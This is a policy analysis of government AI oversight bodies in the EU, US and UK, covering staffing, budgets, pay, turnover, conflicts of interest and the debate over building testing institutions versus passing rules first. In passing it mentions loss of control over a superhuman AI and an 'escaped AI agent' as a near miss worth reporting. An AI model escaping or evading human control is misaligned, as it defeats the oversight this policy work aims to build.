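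When the AI Office began work in June 2024, the EU planned for it to have more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The office had only about 125 in autumn 2025 but had passed 140 by the first half of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units that enforce the AI Act, about half of the office's staff. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 more posts for 2027, if the budget allows. Adding those to the 71 would make about 111, well short of the 200 that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called for in 2024.

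### Authorized and appropriated money

Figures for the US center range from $10 million to $100 million a year because they come from different stages of the budget process. An authorization is a law that allows Congress to fund something and often names an amount. An appropriation is a separate law that lets the agency spend the money. The main figures are

- $10 million, the most that Congress appropriated for fiscal 2026
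- $20 million, the yearly authorization in the House bill
- $28 million, the administration's request for fiscal 2027
- $100 million, the authorization that Jay Obernolte proposed and withdrew

The wording that accompanied the 2026 appropriation set a maximum for the center's funding but no minimum. Federal Budget IQ quotes it as providing "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work, but "up to" $10 million for the center. NIST could have given the center $3 million and stayed within those terms.

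*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the administration proposed raising the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's overall budget by 28%, excluding projects that members of Congress had added. The request is evidence against the idea that the administration was depriving the center of money. But the White House was tightening its control over the center in the same year, so the center could have ended up with far more money and less independence.

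The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the center to have more money, estimated in spring 2026 that the center actually had about $15 million to spend. The extra money came from a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Once the loan ran out, the center would lose a third of the $15 million unless Congress replaced it.

The think tank estimated that a basic version of the center would cost $26 million a year, and one that could do everything in the AI Action Plan would cost $84 million. It also calculated that if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as Britain does, the total would be $850 million. That comparison is weak, because testing a model doesn't cost more in a country with a bigger budget.

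It puts the cost of a technical employee, including overhead, at about $350,000 a year. At that price, $10 million would pay for roughly 28 people, with nothing left for computing power. The center could have more staff if other agencies lent it people.

### Competing with company pay

The ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was capped at about $195,000 in 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the federal cap and senior researchers five times the cap or more. That would be about $390,000 for a new PhD and nearly $1 million or more for a senior researcher.

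Special hiring rules let an agency pay above the normal scale or skip some hiring steps. The US center can use a few of these rules to hire senior scientists. The cap on technical experts that Roll Call reported matters as much as the funding debate, because extra money is less useful to an office that cannot hire experts.

The UK institute adds a technical allowance to ordinary civil service salaries. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice, lists a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395 for its highest technical grade. The total of £145,000 is about what the ordinary American pay scale allows, so pay alone cannot explain why the British team is larger. Two likely reasons are its bigger budget and its freedom to hire foreigners. The head of one of its red teams, which try to break models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American who turned down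 the technology industry in San Francisco.

The AI Office offers lower pay and hires only EU citizens. Its hiring takes several months, and a researcher who follows the Office told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. It also faced political pressure to balance nationalities. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty the following autumn.

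Some people accept the lower pay anyway. The New York Times reported that many of the UK institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty". Government can offer them access to unreleased models from several companies and work that affects policy. But an office that relies on people who come for a limited time has to keep finding replacements.

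### How turnover limits expertise

A simple model shows why this matters:

next year's experienced staff = this year's experienced staff × retention rate + hires

In an example with invented numbers, two offices each start with 40 experienced people. Their budgets grow, so each hires 12 people in the first year and increases its hiring by two people every year after that. Office A keeps 90% of its staff each year, and office B keeps 60%.

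| Year | Hires | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 12 | 48 | 36 |
| 2 | 14 | 57 | 36 |
| 3 | 16 | 67 | 37 |
| 4 | 18 | 79 | 40 |
| 5 | 20 | 91 | 44 |

Office B hires 80 people in five years and ends up with four more than it started with. If both offices then kept hiring 20 people a year, their staff would level off where departures equal hires:

- office A: 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200
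- office B: 20 ÷ 0.40 = 50

Raising office B's retention rate from 60% to 75% would raise its staff limit from 50 to 80. To reach 80 through hiring alone, it would need 32 new people a year instead of 20. An office in this position might do better to spend new money on raises than on extra posts.

The model favors office B because it counts every new hire as experienced from the first day. It also gives all staff equal value, although losing the one person who understands a company's safeguards could do more damage than losing five others.

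The AI Office's new contracts last one year at first and six years at most. Even if everyone stayed as long as possible, the Office would have to replace about a sixth of the 40 new staff, or six or seven people, each year in the long run. It could avoid some of this turnover by moving good people into permanent jobs.

No reliable turnover rate is available for any of these bodies. The UK institute's technical staff grew from about 90 to more than 100 between August 2025 and June 2026, but these totals don't show how many people left. Its directors have also changed, and the advertisement for the latest one included a non-binding request to stay for three years.

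New offices are also exposed to cuts that target probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires and easier to dismiss. In an office barely a year old, that could be nearly everyone. In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was about to fire its probationary employees. Axios described the AI Safety Institute as gutted, but later reported that the institute had narrowly escaped large cuts. NIST lost about 420 employees that year, but the total does not show how many came from the institute.

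### What stays when people leave

Software is the easiest thing to keep when staff leave. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect framework would still work if everyone who wrote it resigned, and in June 2026 the institute released more of the code behind its evaluations. Written methods also last, but they can leave out the judgment an experienced tester uses to decide whether a strange result shows a real danger or a broken test.

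Test sets may go out of date faster than their builders expect. The Institute for Progress assumes that the center's tests, once built, can run for many years without major updates. But in the joint American and British study of Kimi K3, the strongest American models already completed most of the simulated attack, which left little room to measure improvement. An office that loses the people who build tests could soon be using ones that nearly every new model passes.

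Classified access is harder to pass on. When staff leave, an agency keeps its secure rooms and its agreements with intelligence services, but new employees need clearance before using them. Working relationships are also hard to pass on. A testing agreement still applies after its negotiator leaves, but the replacement may not know which engineer at the company answers questions candidly.

### Moving between institutes and companies

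Several senior people at the UK institute came from the companies it tests. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, previously worked at Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led a governance team at OpenAI. The AI Office hired Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. At least two AI Office staff moved to the UK institute in 2025. These moves spread knowledge that is hard to write down, such as where developers usually cut corners before a launch.

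Staff ties to AI companies also create conflicts of interest. A tester who owns shares in a developer could lose money from a bad finding, and one who hopes to work there later has a reason to be lenient. Paul Pierson argues that an industry gains influence when government depends on its skilled people, and this applies even if nobody acts in bad faith. The examples named here are mostly people joining government, but employers tend to publicize arrivals more than departures, so the examples are weak evidence of how many testers later join AI companies.

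Selling shares removes one conflict of interest, but it can mean giving up a large gain. Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, sold an early stake in Anthropic after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 a valuation of $900 billion seemed possible. Few engineers could afford to give up a gain like that, and some would find it hard to sell shares in a private company. An agency could instead keep them off tests of their former employer for a year or two, but a small team might then have nobody left who knows that company well.

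Collin Burns's removal as director of the US center shows how concerns about conflicts of interest can mix with politics. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes *The Washington Post*, whose unnamed sources said officials were worried about Burns's past work at Anthropic. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Burns had also worked at OpenAI. Under an ordinary ethics rule, Burns would have had to disclose any shares and stay out of decisions on both companies. If past work at an unpopular company disqualifies people, the center will have even fewer experts to choose from.

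Companies can also create a conflict of interest by giving resources to a government body. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the UK institute, will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The conflict is less direct than it would be for a body that tests those companies' models, because the lab's job is to detect biological threats.

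### A national AI laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a National AI Laboratory, a federally funded research and development center that an outside organization would run under contract. The California Institute of Technology runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory this way. Its staff would work for the operator, so the AI laboratory could pay more than the civil service and hire faster. It would study how to measure AI models, assess their security risks, and advise on standards and export controls.

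The Federation of American Scientists suggests starting with a few dozen people and a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Its example of a full laboratory is the Software Engineering Institute, which has roughly 700 staff and a yearly budget of about $130 million. That budget is larger than any amount the House committee considered for the US center.

Such a laboratory would probably help most with pay and less with independence. The White House could not dismiss its researchers as easily as it dismissed Burns, but the government would still control the contract and could hold back a report. A contractor also could not decide whether a company may release a model, because federal rules reserve that kind of authority for officials. The proposal also acknowledges past complaints about such centers, including work that spread beyond their original purpose and, at the Energy Department, micromanagement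 after officials tightened oversight.

Recent centers took about 18 months to set up, so one announced in January 2027 might open in the summer of 2028. Commerce would also have to show that it had enough in-house expertise to judge the laboratory's work. The proposal gives that job to the US center, so Congress would still need to pay for experts inside the government.

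## Arguments over building institutions or passing rules first

People who want stronger oversight of AI disagree about what to ask legislators for first. Some want staff and money for a testing body and would leave most rules for later. Others want binding rules now, because they expect a body without powers to achieve little. In 2026 much of this argument was about the US center, because Congress was considering drafts that could take either course.

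### Building the institution first

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) call their plan "radical optionality", the title of the essay announced in LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026). In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but build the capacity to regulate much more powerful systems if they arrive.

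The argument for building institutions first is that nobody knows when advanced AI systems will appear or which risks they will bring, so detailed rules written today will probably be wrong. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, gives an example. In 2024 it cost more than $150 million to train a model with the capabilities implied by 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold that California later adopted. Salvador projected that the same capabilities would cost about $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. A fixed threshold would therefore miss a growing number of capable models, but lowering it would bring in many small firms.

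This is a stronger argument against precise technical limits than against a duty to report accidents, which does not require legislators to predict how models will work. But reporting duties can go wrong too. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report.

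Supporters of building institutions first also say that expertise takes years to build. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* makes government awareness its top priority, because as of 2025 only a handful of people across all three branches understood what was happening in AI. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes compulsory testing by the US center, but only once the center has enough expertise and capacity. OpenAI gives no date and does not say who would decide that the center is ready, so an administration that disliked compulsory testing could postpone it indefinitely by keeping the center small.

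The last argument for building institutions first is that a body that already has staff and methods could quickly use new money and powers after a crisis. Bullock told Transformer that nothing might happen for a while, until a frightening event or an injury suddenly made politicians want a much stronger center.

Mark and Scher (2025) give the best reply in *Governing AI R&D*. They agree that governments have usually acted after a catastrophe, as when the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. But they think a reaction may come too late if people lose control of an AI system more intelligent than humans. A plan that relies on a disaster to produce its rules works only if society can recover from the first disaster. Society could recover from the hack of Hugging Face, which served as a warning, but it may not be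 able to recover from the next incident.

### Passing rules first

Some advocates of binding rules worry that voluntary arrangements give false comfort. After the Hugging Face hack, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said the incident should end "the illusion that voluntary industry initiatives are a substitute for government oversight". Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that "we cannot rely on the goodwill of AI companies". Strait also thinks tests of advanced AI are too immature to rely on heavily, and warned policymakers in UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI* against basing decisions on evaluations alone.

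Strait still called evaluations worth investing in, so this is an argument only against stopping at a testing body. There is little direct evidence that such bodies have kept legislators from passing rules. The nearest example is the British drug scheme of the 1960s, which ministers cited when MPs asked why a law was taking so long.

A related complaint is that building a body uses up political attention. The UK government set out in 2023 to understand AI's risks before regulating, and three years later Parliament had not passed a frontier AI law. But creating a body may take much less political effort than passing a rule. The House science committee voted unanimously to make the US center permanent, and its members gave up little that could have helped them pass a strict rule.

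As rules-first advocates point out, one president or minister can reverse an executive decision, whether it sets a rule or creates a body. President Biden's requirement to share test results lasted less than fifteen months, while the testing center his administration created survived. The risk of reversal is therefore a reason to prefer statutes to executive decisions, for rules and bodies alike.

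Mark and Scher add a legal reason to go to Congress early. American courts expect Congress to clearly authorize any major new power an agency takes on, so the center cannot become a regulator just by testing more models. They also warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI, a problem for a rules-first plan that leaves the details to an agency.

### A small duty and an office to enforce it

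The two camps' proposals overlap more than their slogans suggest. Bullock's list of immediate measures starts with reporting requirements, transparency mandates and whistleblower protections, all of which are rules. *A Playbook for AI Policy* (2024), from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, also combines more government expertise with compulsory incident reporting and oversight of only the most powerful models.

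Pairing a reporting duty with a specialist office makes practical sense, because the duty gives the office information it could not otherwise count on, and the office has staff who can assess the reports. California requires reports but has no specialist office to read them, and no reporting duty supports the specialists at the US center.

The Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft from June 2026, would combine institution-building with rules in one law. According to Cybersecurity Dive, large developers would have to publish risk assessments and hire auditors licensed by the center. Transformer notes that developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations. FedScoop reports that the draft would authorize $100 million a year for the center in fiscal 2027 to 2029.

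A package also gives more people something to oppose. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Transformer judged that the draft's preemption of state laws had all but ended its chances in that Congress. The sponsors then began to split it up and introduced the part on audits and transparency as a separate bill.

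Khan worries most that if Congress splits a package and passes the quick parts first, state duties will disappear before the federal ones work. Congress can preempt state laws with a single sentence, but methods for measuring loss of control will take years to develop.

### Approving models before understanding them

An approval law bars a company from releasing a product until a regulator agrees that tests show it is safe. Daniel Carpenter, who studies agency reputation, and Carson Ezell examined whether this could work for frontier AI. Salvador's proposal addresses two of the problems they raised: regulators may wrongly assume that future harms will resemble past ones when they set standards, and there may be too many firms to supervise. Salvador considers the second problem minor as long as training a frontier model stays very expensive. The first is harder to solve, particularly for a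 new regulator, because AI has few past disasters to learn from.

Salvador doubts that an agency without technical expertise could reliably check companies' experiments. The FAA service that certifies aircraft has more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors and other specialists. But an AI regulator might manage with fewer people, because developers could do most of the testing and only a few models would need review at once. The regulator would also learn from each application and see confidential results from every company.

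The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that approval power can create expertise. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, governments should create the power before the science exists, because the power gives companies a reason to develop it.

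A regulator with few scientists could make companies produce more evidence, but judging that evidence requires someone who can notice what is missing, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. The FDA had spent three decades inspecting and seizing products before it began to review new drugs in 1938, so its history does not show that approval works without prior expertise. Salvador supports approval but would first improve evaluations, define when a model is ready for release, and find ways to track computing power. If Congress gave a regulator the power to approve models now, the regulator could probably start work, but its early decisions would depend heavily on the companies' own tests.

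### Opponents who expect licensing

Some critics fear that government testing will grow into control over what companies may release. Writing for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Loesel (2026) uses China as the example in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*. In 2022 China required internet platforms to register their algorithms. In 2023 it added security assessments for public AI services, and regulators later began to withhold approval until a model's answers were ideologically acceptable. Loesel expects any government that controls releases to demand concessions, and later administrations to demand different ones.

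Loesel recommends that companies keep giving the US center models voluntarily, as an alternative to compulsory review. Adam Thierer rejects a new regulator altogether. In a passage quoted in the R Street Institute's *We absolutely do not need an FDA for AI*, Thierer says that America had no "Federal Internet Agency" for the digital revolution and "does not need a Department of AI now".

Bullock admits that a government given the capacity to regulate may seem likely to look for reasons to regulate, despite promises not to use that capacity too early. Bullock responds that public demand for regulation may surge anyway, and that companies would then prefer a government able to regulate competently and narrowly.

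A stronger answer comes from June 2026, about a month after Loesel's article, when the Commerce Secretary used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The voluntary testing that Loesel recommended was already in place. Officials had this leverage without an approval law or the published criteria that a good one would include. Loesel could fairly reply that a new statute would only give officials a second source of leverage. Congress could address this by making the new process the only legal way to hold back a model on safety grounds.

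### Why companies support a federal center

OpenAI and Anthropic both want a larger federal role, but on different terms. Anthropic (2026) published its framework eight days after OpenAI's.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | By the center before release, once it is ready | By an independent evaluator, within six months of the law |
| Power to block a model | None | Several options, some through the courts |
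| If the evaluator runs out of time | The developer may release the model | The agency could act against the developer |
| State laws | Preempted on the same risks once the federal framework is in place | Preempted only by a rigorous federal law, and narrowly |

OpenAI's proposal would place real burdens on the company, such as yearly audits and continued liability for severe harm, which supports the view that OpenAI is partly motivated by the public interest. But the overseer it describes would also be convenient for OpenAI. The center could not stop a release, and it would develop some of its methods with the companies it measured. Khan points out that the testing requirement would bind companies only as far as the center had the capacity to test, so a small budget would weaken the rule without any change in the law. OpenAI would also answer to one federal overseer on frontier safety instead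 of several states.

Anthropic's plan is harder to explain as a wish for a friendly regulator. It covers only developers with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, so it would not shut out small rivals. Anthropic also funds a group that opposes preemption without stronger federal safeguards. It says this work is not for its own benefit, but a company's statement about its motives is weak evidence. Its conduct after the plan appeared is better evidence. The government restricted Anthropic's own models two days later, and the company continued to support a legal power to block releases even though that position now worked against its interests.

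Even so, parts of Anthropic's framework would suit the company. It would allow 15 days to report an incident, compared with New York's 72 hours. Its definition of an incident closely follows California's, which did not cover the Hugging Face hack. One of its suggested safeguards would stop the agency from blocking a model based on its own risk assessment. The agency would have to rely on a finding by the developer or an independent evaluator, so a skilled government testing team would have little to decide.

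Both companies support compulsory oversight, but they also accepted the president's offer of voluntary oversight when they signed the White House accord in September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### A calculation with invented numbers

We can use a simple model with invented numbers to see which assumptions matter. Suppose a legislature can either create a testing body without powers or pass a modest rule with no expert body behind it. There is a 50% chance that, halfway through the next ten years, a crisis will make it possible to pass a strong law.

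| | Body now | Rule now |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving until the crisis | 70% | 80% |
| Chance of a strong law after the crisis, if it survives | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of a strong law after the crisis, if it does not | 20% | 20% |

The chance of getting a strong law is then

- body now: 0.5 × (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 24%
- rule now: 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 18%

The body ranks higher because, under the model's assumptions, its staff will have a proposal ready and can help legislators pass it. The chance of a crisis does not affect the ranking, because it multiplies both results equally. The rule would rank higher only if the body's chance of survival fell from 70% to below 40%.

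The ranking is more sensitive to false comfort. If having a testing body reassures legislators, the chance of a strong law will be lower than 60%. If that chance is below about 43%, passing the rule first ranks higher.

So far the model includes only what happens after a crisis, so it undervalues the rule, which takes effect at once. If a strong law would protect people for the last five of the ten years, the body produces an average of 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 years of strong protection and the rule 0.18 × 5 = 0.9. But the rule also has an 80% chance of lasting through the first five years, which adds an average of four years of modest protection. The rule is better overall if a year of modest protection is worth more than 7.5% of a year of strong protection, since (1.2 − 0.9) ÷ 4 = 0.075.

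That threshold is low, so the most important assumption is how much the early rule is worth. Supporters of building the institution first can reply that voluntary testing also prevents some harm. If a year of voluntary testing is worth 10% of a year under a strong law, the threshold rises to about 16%. They can also argue that a badly written rule does more harm than good.

Passing both should do better than passing either alone. With the rule's 80% chance of survival and the body's 60% chance of a strong law, the result is 26%. But the package may fail, and with neither a body nor a rule the chance of a strong law is only 10%. An advocate who could certainly get the body alone should hold out for the package only if its chance of passing is above about 88%. This threshold would be much lower if the early rule had some value of its own, or if the advocate could still get the body after the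 package failed.

### What advocates could ask for

Some requests, such as giving an oversight body a statutory basis, would make sense under almost any of these views. Advocates can ask for that separately from the power to block models, which is likely to attract far more opposition. The British petition *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body*, listed on Parallel Parliament, asks for both.

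Protected funding could come from fees on developers, as in New York. Salvador notes that company fees provided slightly more than half of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety in 2024. Fees can make an agency too eager to please the companies that pay them. A legislature could reduce this risk by using a formula to set the fees, so that the agency does not have to negotiate them.

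A duty to publish should include a deadline and a requirement that the body announce when it is withholding a report. Under such a requirement, members of Congress would have learned of the US center's halt in June 2026 directly rather than from press reports.

Most proposals don't describe the power to demand information in enough detail. Khan suggests specifying what a report must contain, how often developers must file it and who settles disputes over redactions. Developers would also file a complete confidential copy, so that officials could check what the public version left out. The definition of an incident should include near misses, so that the office can learn about an escaped AI agent before it hurts someone.

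Review dates would let legislators correct early mistakes. Anthropic suggests that an agency reconsider at least once a year which developers the law covers. A review date is safer than an expiry date, which would let opponents end the law by blocking its renewal. OpenAI's plan would begin compulsory testing once the center is ready. Congress could improve that plan by setting a start date, as the EU did for its enforcement powers, and requiring a new vote to postpone it.
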